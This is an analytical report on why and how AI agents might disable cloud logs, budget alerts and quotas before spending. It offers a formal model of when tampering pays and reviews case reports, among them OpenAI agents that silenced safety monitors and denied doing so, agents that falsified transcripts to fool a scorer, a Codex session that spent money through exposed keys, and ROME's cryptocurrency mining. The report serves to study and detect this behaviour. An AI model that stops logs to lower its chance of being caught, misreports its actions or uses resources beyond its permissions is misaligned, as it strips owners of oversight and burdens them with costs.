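The provider records the request to stop a log, so the log's last useful entry can set off an alarm. MITRE's *Detection Strategy for Disable or Modify Cloud Logs* (DET0289, 2025) uses this event as its main signal on AWS. At the invented firm, the alarm could have gone out a few minutes after nine on Friday evening. If AWS had held the quota request for review, the warning would have arrived before the agent spent anything on the extra processors.

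An alarm that depends on a log may not reach anyone after that log stops. GuardDuty avoids this problem by reading its own copy of CloudTrail's events, so it can report that somebody has disabled a trail. But GuardDuty is optional, and an administrator can switch it off. AWS also rates the disabling of a trail as low severity by default, so engineers who receive only serious findings would never see it.

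MITRE's *Impair Defenses* (2020), the predecessor of its current entry on logs, notes that the sudden loss of a log source may also be a sign that somebody has disabled it. If an account normally produces entries every few minutes, an hour without any is suspicious. Checking for gaps works even when an intruder has broken the log indirectly, such as by changing its encryption key. It is much weaker if the intruder has only narrowed what the log records, because entries keep arriving.

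For stopped or altered cloud logging services, MITRE's strategy leaves the defender to choose which regions to watch and to list the roles that may stop or change logging. If an agent borrows an administrator's role that is on the list, it can stop logging without setting off the alarm. The firm could avoid this by giving the agent its own role and leaving that role off the list.

Quota changes leave similar traces. AWS says it records each request for an increase as a management event, and an owner can attach an alarm to it. In its detection strategy DET0492, MITRE recommends looking for a sudden rise in quota requests followed by new machines. This matches the third and fourth steps of the airflow example, so the strategy is a good starting point for detecting this failure in an agent. To use it, the defender must combine records of who acted, which settings changed and which machines started.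 A firm could extend it to the first two steps by adding alarms for a stopped trail and an edited budget.

Rules that detect cryptocurrency mining would help less. GuardDuty can report machines that contact addresses linked to cryptocurrency, according to AWS's *Resource Hijacking* (2024), and MITRE recommends watching for connections to mining services and for new machines in unused regions. The airflow simulations would contact no mining service, and the agent would probably run them in the firm's usual region. An engineer could still see the sudden jump in processor use, but might correctly attribute it to a big job.

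### How far the comparison with agents goes

The technical lessons from human intrusions apply well to agents. An agent that stops a trail uses the same permission as an intruder and leaves the same entry in the event history. Alarms on settings changes therefore work against both, provided the agent's role isn't exempt. MITRE's advice to limit who can change logs and request quotas also applies to agents with little adjustment.

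An intruder first has to steal a credential, and often has to find a second one with more permissions. Each step gives the defender a chance to notice an unfamiliar address or a login at an odd hour. An agent already has a valid credential from its owner and works from a place the owner expects. Sharp is a better comparison than APT29 in this respect because his employer had given him his access, but he disguised his connection, which an agent might have no reason to do.

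Secrecy matters to intruders because they lose their access when somebody notices them. An agent working on an ordinary task might stop an audit trail and then mention it in its summary. The change would then be easier to discover, provided somebody read the summary before the bill arrived. Some of Festinger's methods are also less relevant to such an agent. If it wanted to finish a batch of simulations, for example, it would gain nothing from sending the firm's log to an outsider.

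Intruders and agents also have different reasons to stop spending. A cryptocurrency miner pays nothing for the victim's machines, so every extra machine is profitable and the miner has a reason to keep going until somebody intervenes. The agent needs only enough processors to finish by Monday. A task with a clear end can limit the cost even when the controls have failed, but the charges continue if the agent never turns the machines off.

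The comparison with human intruders is weakest on frequency. According to MITRE, the October 2026 version of the catalogue covers 178 groups that target companies' systems, and the cloud-log entry lists one group. These figures don't give a meaningful rate, because many groups never touch cloud accounts and MITRE doesn't record every case. Even an accurate rate for intruders would be of little use for predicting what agents do, since intruders have already decided to break in. The useful figure for agents would be how often they tamper per thousand tasks done with administrative access.

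The catalogue is also unlikely to supply that figure, because MITRE requires evidence of use by a real adversary. The October version includes a campaign in which an AI system assisted a breach of Mexican government infrastructure, and MITRE would presumably accept more cases of adversaries using AI. But if a firm found that its own agent had stopped an audit trail to finish a job on time, the case would probably not qualify unless an outsider had taken control of the agent.

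## Why an agent might disable a control before it spends

Suppose the event history at the invented airflow firm shows that the agent's credential stopped the audit trail just after nine on Friday evening, but not why. The agent might have been following an instruction, removing something that blocked its task, or trying to hide what it did next, or an outsider might have taken control of it. The firm needs to know which, because a clearer instruction would prevent only some of these.

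### Four routes to the same action

The simplest explanation is that someone told the agent to do it. An engineer who wants to save on storage might tell the agent to turn off logging and then forget about it. An agent can also apply an instruction to a control it wasn't meant to cover. In the first of the two cases OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, a researcher told an agent not to post in the company's chat app while searching it. According to Zorz, the agent first concluded that this rule didn't cover automatic safety alerts, and a second agent working under it agreed. The first agent then reversed that decision and ordered the alerts silenced.

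Investigators can test this explanation by clarifying the instruction and running the task again. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues that tested whether models would avoid being shut down partway through a task. One model, Grok 4, still avoided shutdown 67% of the time after the researchers clarified that it should happen even if it interfered with the task. When they gave shutdown priority over every other instruction, the model avoided it 2% of the time. The drop suggests that the model was mostly weighing one instruction against another, though unclear wording probably doesn't fully explain a rate as high as 67%.

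An outsider can hijack an agent by planting instructions in something it reads, such as a web page or a file. The agent then uses its own valid credential for the outsider's purposes. The planted text may survive in the agent's saved inputs, and the new machines may be doing work unrelated to the task, such as mining cryptocurrency on the 5,000 processors instead of running the firm's simulations. An outsider who steals the credential could make the same requests without involving the agent, but then the agent's notes should not mention them.

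In the third route, the agent removes an obstacle. It tries to start more machines, the provider refuses because of the quota, and the agent asks for a higher one. An investigator would expect to find a refused request shortly before the change. The agent may not be trying to avoid oversight, in which case it may well mention the change in its summary.

In the fourth, the agent weakens a control to conceal something from whoever judges its work, such as the owner, a safety monitor or a program that scores the result. A change that did not help the task suggests this motive, and so does a false account of the change. In OpenAI's second case, an agent removed a monitor while copying code, and replaced a test that required monitoring with one that required its absence. The agent denied removing the monitor when the user asked. The denial is good evidence that the agent hid the change afterward,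 but weaker evidence that it made the change to hide something, because ABC News reports that the agent was trying to match a reference version of the code.

Even when an agent has deleted records, investigators may not be able to tell why. Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics firm, found that OpenAI's agents had erased records while collecting data from 55 websites, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites*. The firm could not establish whether the agents meant to hide what they had done or were responding to the constraints of a test.

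### The argument that most goals favour tampering

When an agent removes an obstacle or conceals its work, it uses means that nobody asked for. According to a long-standing argument, capable agents will tend to do this because resources and freedom from interference help with almost any goal. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) predicted that sufficiently advanced AI systems would have tendencies to avoid harm to themselves and to acquire resources, among other "drives", unless someone explicitly counteracted them.

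*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the argument its best-known form, the instrumental convergence thesis. According to this thesis, achieving certain intermediate goals would raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom was mainly concerned with agents far more intelligent than any human. He argued that even a small goal can create a use for more resources. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep acquiring resources to check its count, as long as it gave up nothing by doing so.

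The same could happen with the airflow job. An agent that finished the batch on Saturday could keep 5,000 processors busy until Monday by rerunning the simulations to check the results. Because the firm pays for the machines, the agent would have little reason to skip the extra checks unless it cared about the firm's money. Giving an agent a task with a clear end is therefore a less reliable limit on spending than it seems.

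In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a similar argument about power in general. He limited it to agents that plan, understand their strategic situation and pursue problematic objectives. His examples of unintended power-seeking include resisting attempts to monitor the agent and gaining access to money or computing resources. An agent that disabled an audit log and then raised a quota would be doing both.

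### The critics' reply

Bostrom's thesis infers that an agent will probably pursue something from the fact that it would be useful to have, and his critics dispute this inference. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the wealth, and he might fail. An agent that only wanted to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would also be irrational to gather resources first, since that would delay the delivery.

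Gallow also tests the claim for arbitrary goals. He imagines drawing an agent's desires at random from all possible desires, and asks whether a rational agent with *n* options would choose a particular kind of option more than 1/*n* of the time. He finds no bias toward acquiring resources or surviving, but he does find biases toward leaving less to chance, keeping one's current desires, and having more choices later. Gallow says the last of these isn't the same as a bias toward resources, though the two may overlap in particular decisions, so it wouldn't necessarily favour a higher quota.

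*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) adds that agents have more than one goal. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Likewise, an agent could see that more processors would help and still leave its quota alone because it also valued staying within its owner's budget. Thorstad mainly argues against the claim that AI agents will disempower humanity, which would require a far stronger motive than editing a budget alert. He admits that he sometimes bends his scruples, and raising an alert's threshold is closer to that than to robbing a bank.

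Others defend part of the thesis. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that the thesis contains some truth but may predict little, because it is often impossible to rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. *The Veto Variable* (2026) answers Gallow with an argument that doesn't depend on picking goals at random, but concedes that a prediction requires knowing the size of an incentive as well as its direction.

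The doubts about arbitrary goals matter less for the airflow agent than for the agents these philosophers had in mind, because its owner chose its goal and more processors would help achieve it. Gallow's point about downsides is harder to answer, since extra processors can be useful and still not be worth the risk of tampering with a control.

### A simple model of when tampering pays

The trade-off can be put in a short inequality. Let *V* be the value to the agent of finishing the task, and let *p0* and *p1* be its chances of finishing without and with tampering. Let *q* be the chance that somebody catches the agent if it tampers, and *C* the cost to the agent if they do. The agent can expect *p0V* if it leaves the controls alone and *p1V − qC* if it tampers. Tampering therefore pays when

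(*p1* − *p0*)*V* > *qC*

Suppose that *p0* is 0.2, *p1* is 0.9, *V* is 100 and *C* is 200. Tampering raises the expected value of the task from 20 to 90, a gain of 70. The expected loss from tampering is 100 if *q* is 0.5 and 20 if *q* is 0.1. Tampering is worthwhile only if *q* is below 0.35, the point at which the expected loss equals the gain.

Of these numbers, *C* is the hardest to estimate. An agent has no salary to lose. Its owner might undo its work or withdraw its credential, and a developer might retrain the model, but these count toward *C* only if the agent cares about them. If it doesn't, *C* is zero, and tampering is worthwhile to the agent whenever it helps with the task, however good the monitoring. If catching the agent would also end the job, *C* must include the value of the lost work.

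The model also explains why the log could be the first target. Stopping the log doesn't make the simulations run any faster, so it leaves *p1* unchanged, but it can reduce *q* for everything that follows. Suppose *q* is 0.5 with the log running and 0.1 without it:

- If the agent only raises the quota, it gains 70 at an expected cost of 100, so it loses 30 overall.
- If it only stops the log, it gains nothing and takes a risk.
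- If it stops the log and then raises the quota, it gains 70 at an expected cost of 20, so it comes out 50 ahead.
- If it raises the quota and then stops the log, the log already contains the quota request, so *q* stays close to 0.5.

Disabling the budget alert is less urgent. Spending would take hours to reach the alert's threshold, so the agent could start the machines first and edit the alert later that night.

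Stopping the audit log before spending makes sense only if the agent believes that this makes discovery less likely. If the firm has an alarm for a stopped log, stopping it might raise the probability of discovery, *q*, to 0.6. The expected cost would then be 120, and the agent would do better to leave the log running. An agent that doesn't know about the alarm could still stop the log in the mistaken belief that this lowers *q*.

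In a later essay, Carlsmith argues that an agent will seek power only if it prefers doing so to its best alternative, so having some incentive is not enough. One factor he lists is inhibition, the agent's dislike of what it would have to do to get power. This covers Thorstad's reason for not robbing the bank. The model can include inhibition as a term, *I*, added to the right-hand side. At a *q* of 0.1, any *I* above 50 would stop the agent from tampering, even though it would probably get away with it.

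Improving the honest alternative can have the same effect. If the agent could ask an engineer for more processors on Friday night and usually get an answer, *p0* might rise to 0.8. The agent would then gain only 10 by tampering, less than its expected loss of 20.

However, an agent's inhibitions can be too narrow. Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* describes the worry that a very capable AI system could get around a ban on, for example, lying by finding a deception that didn't meet its own definition of a lie. Similarly, an agent that would never disable a log might be willing to limit it to events that read settings without changing them.

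### Calculation or habit

A language-model agent may disable a control without calculating that doing so will help it spend. According to Carlsmith's framework, a language model may be able to plan without a plan driving what it does in a particular case. Training could explain the behaviour instead. Developers reward models for completing tasks, and an agent can often complete a blocked task by working around the obstacle. A model often rewarded for this might treat a quota or a monitor as another obstacle, without considering who would notice.

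Thorstad describes simpler systems that learned such habits. One agent, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests when it was put somewhere with plenty of keys. He doubts that modern language models would make such crude mistakes, because they understand what people want. The first OpenAI case is a reason for caution about that, because the agent had correctly worked out that its instruction didn't cover the alerts and silenced them anyway.

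OpenAI is trying to determine whether its agents were overzealous in following instructions or have a particular tendency to evade monitoring, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). ABC News reports that OpenAI also suggested "benign" over-persistence as an explanation, which is close to the habit explanation.

The two explanations predict different responses to a change in *q*. A calculating agent should tamper less often if researchers tell it about a second log that it can't reach, while an agent acting out of habit should carry on as before. Rewording an error message should make little difference to a calculating agent, but it might stop a habit that depended on the old wording.

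Training could also blur this distinction. If developers penalised tampering only when they noticed it, the model might learn a habit of tampering when nobody was looking. Its behaviour would fit the inequality even if the model calculated nothing, and it would be just as dangerous to the firm.

Zorz lists three methods that OpenAI plans to use. Paired evaluations presumably compare two versions of a task that differ in one respect, such as whether the component in the way is a safety monitor or an ordinary tool. Resampling repeats an agent's run from the same point, which should show whether a decision to disable the monitor was typical or a fluke. The third method is to examine the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it works, for signs of what led to the decision.

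### What the order of actions reveals

Most firms can't run such tests, but they may have a record of which setting changed first. In the airflow example, each explanation predicts a different record:

| Explanation | First change | Other changes | What the agent tells its owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Whatever the agent thinks the instruction covers | None outside the instruction | That it did as the owner asked |
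| Hijacking | Probably the log, if the outsider wants to stay hidden | The quota, if the outsider wants more than 100 processors | Little, or what the outsider dictates |
| Obstacle removal | The quota, after a refused request | None | Possibly the change, as one of its steps |
| Concealment | The log | The quota, and the alert before it goes out | Nothing about the log, or a denial |
| Habit | Whatever produced an error | None, unless another error follows | Whatever it usually reports |

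The agent in the invented example stopped the log, then raised the alert's threshold, then raised the quota. Neither the log nor the alert was blocking the simulations, so a motive of removing obstacles explains only the third change. If there were no instruction to turn off logging and no sign of an outsider, concealment would be the most likely explanation for the first two. If the agent had changed only the quota, its owner would have little reason to suspect concealment. The order of the changes doesn't show whether an agent removes obstacles deliberately or out of habit, because in either case it would change only the limit in its way.

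A log can also be an obstacle, since it might produce an error that holds up the job. In the first OpenAI case, the agent silenced the alerts after the monitor had stalled. A budget alert can block work too, if the owner has set it to trigger a response that prevents new machines from being created. An investigator should check whether an error or a refused request came just before the change. If a log was working normally and the agent stopped it without being told to, it is much less plausible that the agent was removing an obstacle.

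An agent may conceal what it did even if it leaves the log intact. If it knew that the event history is always on, it might see no point in stopping the trail and instead leave the quota increase out of its summary.

Researchers who want to compare these explanations need test tasks in which an ordinary limit blocks the work and the log does not. Automatically written tests may not supply enough of them. For *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026) had to screen generated scenarios for repeated patterns, such as a monitor that is offline, a supervisor who asks for something unethical, or a promise that no one will know. Those patterns are more useful for studying instructions and concealment than for studying an agent that has run out of processors.

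## Case reports of agents that overspent, got round limits or altered records

Public case reports describe agents that overspent and agents that altered records, but none describes an agent that weakened a control and then used the weakness to buy something. In most of the cases here, an agent ran up a bill without changing the controls.

The reports also vary in reliability. One developer published an account backed by invoices and a usage export, and outside investigators analysed more than a thousand transcripts from another incident. The largest bill that appears to be confirmed is an unnamed company's, and the only public source for it is a short case study.

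### A Codex session that found another way to pay

In mid-July 2026 a developer split the large job of analysing a collection of images and videos among ten sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. *My codex session hit its subscription limit* (2026), the developer's post on OpenAI's community forum, describes what happened in one of them. The sessions ran on a ChatGPT subscription, which covers a limited amount of use for a fixed price. Each agent was instructed to keep working until its batch was complete. The instructions banned the ChatGPT website but didn't mention OpenAI's metered service, which charges for every request, because the developer had no plan to use it.

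The agents worked in the folder of the developer's application, where a configuration file held live keys for OpenAI's and Google's metered services. Nobody had given the agents those keys for this job, but any program they ran could read the file.

One agent wrote four programs to process its batch through the metered services and a fifth to check the results. The first draft had a setting for switching between OpenAI and Google. The agent checked that it could reach OpenAI's service, then wrote the next program while it waited for the first replies.

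OpenAI's usage export lists 1,917 requests on 19 July, all made with one key. They used about 62 million tokens, the fragments of text that providers charge for. The day's use cost roughly $453, and automatic top-ups charged the developer's card three times, for $329.25 in total. Google also charged for some use, but the agent and the developer's application used the same Google key, so the developer can't tell how much of that bill was the agent's.

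The developer had already set a $600 monthly spending limit for the organisation, alerts at 80% and 100% of that amount, and a $600 monthly maximum on automatic top-ups. The July bill still came to $812.47. The developer concludes that the limit worked only as a notification, which would fit how OpenAI's project budgets worked in 2025. The three top-ups stayed well below the top-up maximum, so that setting didn't block them. Even if the spending limit had blocked spending at $600, it would have saved only $212.47, because it applied to the whole organisation rather than to this job.

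Codex's own log of requests showed none of these calls, so anyone who checked only that log would have concluded that the agent had stayed within its subscription. The agent had started its programs as separate processes that contacted the metered services directly, and the log showed only that it had run some scripts. OpenAI offers customers a log of requests to the metered service, but the developer hadn't turned it on, and it doesn't cover requests made before it is turned on. The developer found the charges on the billing dashboard.

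The order of events is less certain than the post's title suggests. According to the developer, the session hit its subscription limit and the agent then wrote the programs. But the post cites its evidence by line number in a 4,439-line transcript, and those line numbers suggest the opposite order. Code for the programs appears in the first 17 lines, the check that OpenAI's service was reachable is near line 1,100, and the message about the limit is at the end. The developer also describes that message as the last thing on the session's screen. The agent presumably needed the subscription to write code, so it is hard to see how it could have written four programs after using the subscription up.

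There may be an innocent explanation, such as an earlier limit that the excerpts leave out. But if the line numbers reflect the real order, the agent chose the metered service while it could still work on the subscription. It may have expected to reach the subscription's limit, or found the metered service better suited to a large batch. The published excerpts don't show a refusal that would suggest the agent was removing an obstacle.

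In either case this is a bypass. The agent changed no setting, and the subscription limit still restricted use of the subscription as intended. The agent had no administrative access and needed only a key that somebody had left accessible.

The developer has the usage export, five invoices, screenshots and excerpts from the transcript, which makes this the best-documented spending case of the group. OpenAI's support staff confirmed that scripts calling the service with a key from a local file incur metered charges. They didn't confirm this incident, and they closed the case without a refund.

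The $78,000 estimate that Cross reported for another Codex run remains unverified. Such estimates can be far too high if they come from a token counter. An agent sends much of the same text to the model again at every step, and providers charge less for repeated text that they have stored, often about a tenth of the normal price. For example, if an agent sends 100 million tokens at a normal price of $5 per million, a counter that ignores the discount would show $500. If 95 million of those tokens were stored repeats at a tenth of the price, the real charge would be $72.50. The $453 in the better-documented case comes from OpenAI's own billing page, so it doesn't have this problem.

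### A network scan that cost $6,531.30

DN42 is a hobbyist network whose members practise running the technology that connects large parts of the internet. In *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, Lan Tian (2026) describes an agent that asked to join on 9 May 2026 to build an index of the network. The agent wrote that its instructions did not let it write code in repositories, and asked an administrator to create its registration. It also wrote that it had a deadline because its AWS key would expire the following week. The members told it to read the registration guide and ask its owner for permission.

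The agent's owner had given it full access to an AWS account. According to InfoQ, the agent decided that the job required five machines with 48 processors each, equipment to spread traffic between them, and spare capacity in case some failed. It planned to scan at 20 gigabits per second. Members of the network estimated that a rented server costing $5 a month could have done the work. The agent then ran its deployment template several times, which duplicated the whole set-up.

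Most of the $6,531.30 bill must have come from the duplicate machines, the network traffic and the other services. At five cents per processor per hour, the rate in the airflow example, one set of machines with 240 processors would cost $12 an hour, or less than $300 for a day.

Members of DN42 may also have increased the bill deliberately. Lan Tian's post has one section on wasting the agent's outgoing traffic, which AWS charges for, and another on trying "tarpits", traps that keep an AI model busy for no purpose. The case is therefore a poor guide to what the agent would have spent without interference.

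The owner shut the agent down after about a day and learned the cost from a card charge. AWS later cut the bill by 71%, to $1,894. InfoQ doesn't mention a budget alert or a cap on the account. If there was none, the agent had no control to disable, get round or outpace, so this was an "overrun" only in a loose sense. An alert might not have changed much anyway, because AWS's cost data is delayed.

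The agent would not write code in a repository without its owner's explicit permission, yet it built thousands of dollars' worth of infrastructure, apparently without asking. Its instructions covered the repository, but there is no sign that they covered spending.

Lan Tian is a good witness to what the agent wrote to the network, because the exchange was public. The bill is harder to check because it belongs to the owner. One member suspected a scam at the time, partly because the talk of deadlines seemed odd and the message didn't sound like an agent's.

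InfoQ discusses the case alongside a $14,000 charge at a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. Attackers had extracted the agency's keys and used them to run AI models. In both cases the first warning was a credit card charge, which doesn't show whether an agent, a thief or an employee spent the money.

### An accounting agent in a loop

The largest of these bills, about $50,000, came from an agent that was supposed to look after accounts. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes it as a case study from Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a survey of what Mandiant and Google's threat-intelligence group observed in the field. The agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 calls to a paid service in less than an hour. The loop also disrupted the company's live business transactions.

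Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, adds details and attributes them to the same case study. The company was a global financial-services provider whose agent reconciled anomalies in a ledger and had read and write access to the billing databases. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, its tool for formatting the record failed, and it kept trying to correct the problem. Churchill runs a business that operates its own agents and uses the story to recommend the business's methods, so these details deserve less weight than the figures.

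The figures imply more than four calls a second at about $3.33 each, compared with an average of about 24 cents in the Codex case. Neither Help Net Security nor Churchill says what the accounting agent was calling. If it was an AI model, each request must have contained a very large amount of text or gone to an unusually expensive model. Without knowing what it was calling, other companies can't easily judge whether their own agents could spend as quickly.

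This is probably an overrun, although the public accounts don't include details of what alerts or limits the company had. Even a budget alert that had not been tampered with would have come too late to prevent a bill that built up in under an hour.

Explaining the case also doesn't require a theory about what the agent wanted, because a conventional program with a badly written retry rule could have made the same 15,000 calls. Unlike such a program, an agent can keep inventing new corrections when the old ones fail. Successive attempts then don't look the same, which may make a loop harder to recognise.

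Mandiant investigates security incidents professionally, so it is a more credible source than an anonymous post, but it also sells security services and has not named the company. The DN42 and Codex accounts are more useful for working out what went wrong, although less well-known people wrote them.

### Falsified transcripts in the Hugging Face incident

The best evidence that agents will alter records comes from a case in which they weren't trying to spend anything. In July 2026 OpenAI ran its agents on ExploitGym, a set of tests in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and prove it by retrieving a secret piece of data called a flag. Some of the tests were accidentally impossible because the specified weakness couldn't be used to break in.

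OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how OpenAI's automated scorer worked.

For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident over six days at OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had a copy of the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning.

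The agents had worked out how to produce the right flags without solving the tests. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and they believed the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained this way. Many therefore researched ways to falsify, edit or delete the transcripts. OpenAI had never implemented the check, so the agents could have passed by just submitting the flags.

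At least 20% of the agents in the sample showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and the estimate was about half under a looser definition. At least 96 transcripts, roughly 7%, contained falsified entries, in which the recorded action or result didn't match what had happened. All the examples the investigators noticed were small, obvious tests. In one, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST" instead. The steps an agent took to prepare the falsification also stayed visible in its transcript.

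Agents found it harder to alter existing records. Some tried deleting log files in their own workspace, though they had correctly worked out that these were not the record that mattered. The investigators, who examined the period up to 13 July, saw no evidence that any agent had erased or rewritten earlier entries in the real transcripts. They were fairly confident about this, but noted that a successful erasure might have left no trace.

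Whenever agents explained in their reasoning why they wanted to alter a transcript, they aimed to fool the automated scorer, never a person. They showed no interest in altering the record of their reasoning, which a scorer could also have read. An agent planning to deceive its owner would presumably have worried about both records.

This is tampering, and it fits the concealment route well because the falsified entries did nothing to solve the tests. It also shows that agents may tamper because of a check that doesn't exist. In terms of the earlier inequality, these agents tampered because they wrongly believed that honest-looking records were the only way to finish the task. Telling an agent that a strict reviewer will read its logs might deter some misconduct, but it could also give the agent a reason to falsify them.

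The agents also used computing power that didn't belong to OpenAI, reaching the internet through a hacked computing environment that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud provider. The incident therefore involved both altered records and another company's resources, which makes it closer to the full sequence than any of the spending cases. But Wijk and colleagues describe the two as separate activities. The agents falsified transcripts to pass their tests, and nothing suggests that the falsified entries hid their use of the Modal environment or made it possible.

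The 7% figure is weak evidence of how often an agent with an ordinary, achievable task would falsify its records. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, but the investigators looked only at those that had used the message board, many of which had impossible tests. For the agents in the sample, the figure is probably too low, because the investigators relied on AI models to search the transcripts and found several falsifications that the search had missed.

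OpenAI set the inquiry's dates, supplied its data and could remove any non-public information before publication. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted in the text. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth an estimated $400,000. The investigators acknowledged that they had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced how they drafted the text. Few companies have allowed outsiders this much access to a live incident, and their report remains the strongest account of agents altering records.

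### Cryptocurrency mining during training

Alibaba's technical report of December 2025 describes how ROME, a coding agent, took computing power for a purpose nobody had requested. The company's researchers were training ROME by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding success. According to the report, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers. The alerts included attempts to reach internal parts of the network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

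The researchers first treated the alerts as an ordinary security problem, such as a break-in. But the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs, so the team compared the alert times with its records of the agent's actions. The alerts matched commands that the agent itself had issued. It had opened a connection to an outside address and used graphics processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. Its tasks didn't request or require either action.

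This case is closest to a bypass. The agent already had access to the processors and didn't switch off any controls, but it used the processors in a way that the training environment's rules failed to prevent. The researchers gave no figure for the cost. They regarded the behaviour as a side effect of training an agent to use tools, which is plausible but doesn't explain why the agent chose mining, since it had no obvious use for the coins.

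How the mining was detected is more instructive than why the agent did it. The firewall that raised the alarm was outside the agent's environment and unconnected with the training task. The training records then showed that the agent was responsible. Neither would have been enough alone, because the firewall couldn't distinguish an agent from an intruder and nobody was searching the training records for mining. The account is brief, though, and comes only from the people who built the agent.

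### Faulty permissions or faulty behaviour

People who examine these incidents tend to blame either the permissions people gave the agent or the agent's behaviour. The disagreement was most public after an outage involving Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. In December 2025, a 13-hour interruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to review their spending, in one region in mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon engineers had let Kiro make changes, and that it had chosen to delete and recreate the environment it was working on.

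Amazon replied that the cause was user error. The engineer had broader permissions than expected, and Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. Amazon later introduced safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

The Kiro outage shows that a tool for monitoring costs can become unavailable without any person or agent intending to avoid it. The outage fits none of the three categories, because the agent broke a service while trying to fix something and bought nothing. Nobody has suggested that Kiro was trying to hide spending.

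The other cases support Amazon's argument. InfoQ traces the DN42 bill to a single credential with unrestricted rights to create machines and no spending limit. A participant in the discussion of the Codex incident called it a governance gap, in which access to a key that could incur charges had served as permission to incur them. The developer largely agreed and didn't regard the agent's behaviour as a malfunction. The agent could not have spent the $453 if the key had not been in the folder.

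One argument for blaming the agent's behaviour is that permission makes an action possible but doesn't explain why the agent chose it. Many engineers have permission to delete a live environment, but very few would do so to fix a small fault. The developer in the Codex case had also used another coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, for years. When a task was about to cost money, Claude Code had always stopped to ask or found a free method. This is weak evidence because it is one person's experience with different tasks, but it suggests that two agents with similar access may treat spending differently.

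The DN42 owner blamed behaviour as well. According to the chat logs, the owner's conclusion was that "next time a better agent is needed."

Permissions and the agent's behavior can both be causes of the same incident. In the Codex case, the charges would have been prevented if the agent had not had the key, or if it had stopped to ask. When either change would have been enough, the argument over the cause is partly about who should have to change. The parties also have an interest in the answer. Amazon sells Kiro, so attributing an incident to permissions protects the product's reputation. The DN42 owner had handed over the AWS key, so attributing the incident to the agent spared the owner some embarrassment.

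Permissions explain much less of the Hugging Face incident. Nobody had given the agents access to Hugging Face. They found exposed credentials on the internet and joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their task. OpenAI's failed isolation was partly to blame, but the agents also went looking for access they didn't have. A company can't prevent that just by checking which permissions it has granted.

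In the accounting agent's case, narrower permissions would have protected the live transactions, as Churchill points out, because an agent that could only propose corrections could not have disrupted them. Narrower permissions might not have prevented the bill, because the agent's job apparently included making paid calls and the problem was that it made too many.

The same habit can also be useful. Another participant in the Codex discussion had often seen the agent switch to a different way of connecting to GitHub, a site for storing code, when the usual way failed. The developer agreed that a coding agent should do exactly this, and wanted it to stop only where a new route cost money. Training an agent to give up at every obstacle would make it much less useful. It is probably better to train it only to recognise when a change of route also changes who pays.

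Permissions are the more practical place for the airflow firm to start. The firm can withdraw an agent's right to edit the budget in an afternoon, and this works whether the agent is scheming, careless or following a bad instruction. But it blocks only the routes that someone thought of. The Codex developer had thought of the ChatGPT website but not the key in the configuration file, and an agent that asked before spending would have protected against both routes.

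These case reports don't show how much the agent and its permissions each contributed, because nobody reran the incidents with only the permissions narrowed or only the agent replaced.

### The cases compared

| Case | Access and controls | What the agent did | Cost | How people found out | Who vouches for it | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex session, July 2026 | Could read live keys in a configuration file. Subscription limit, $600 monthly limit, two alerts and a maximum on top-ups | Wrote programs that used metered services | About $453 from OpenAI in a day, plus an unknown amount from Google | Billing dashboard | The developer, with invoices, a usage export and transcript excerpts | Bypass |
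| DN42 scan, May 2026 | Full access to an AWS account. No known alert or cap | Built far more than the job needed, and duplicated it | $6,531.30, later cut to $1,894 | Card charge about a day later | A network engineer who published the exchanges. The bill is the owner's | Overrun, loosely |
| Accounting agent, reported September 2026 | Read and write access to billing databases. Spending controls unknown | Kept retrying a failed correction through paid calls | About $50,000 in under an hour | Unknown | A security firm's case study of an unnamed company | Probably overrun |
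| Hugging Face incident, July 2026 | Test environments that OpenAI meant to isolate. Transcripts of actions and reasoning | Falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts to satisfy a scorer | No spending involved in the falsification | A search of about 1,300 transcripts | Three outside investigators, with OpenAI able to redact | Tampering, with no link to a purchase |
| ROME, reported December 2025 | Training servers with graphics processors, behind a firewall | Mined cryptocurrency and opened an outside connection | No figure | Firewall alerts matched with training records | The agent's developers | Bypass |
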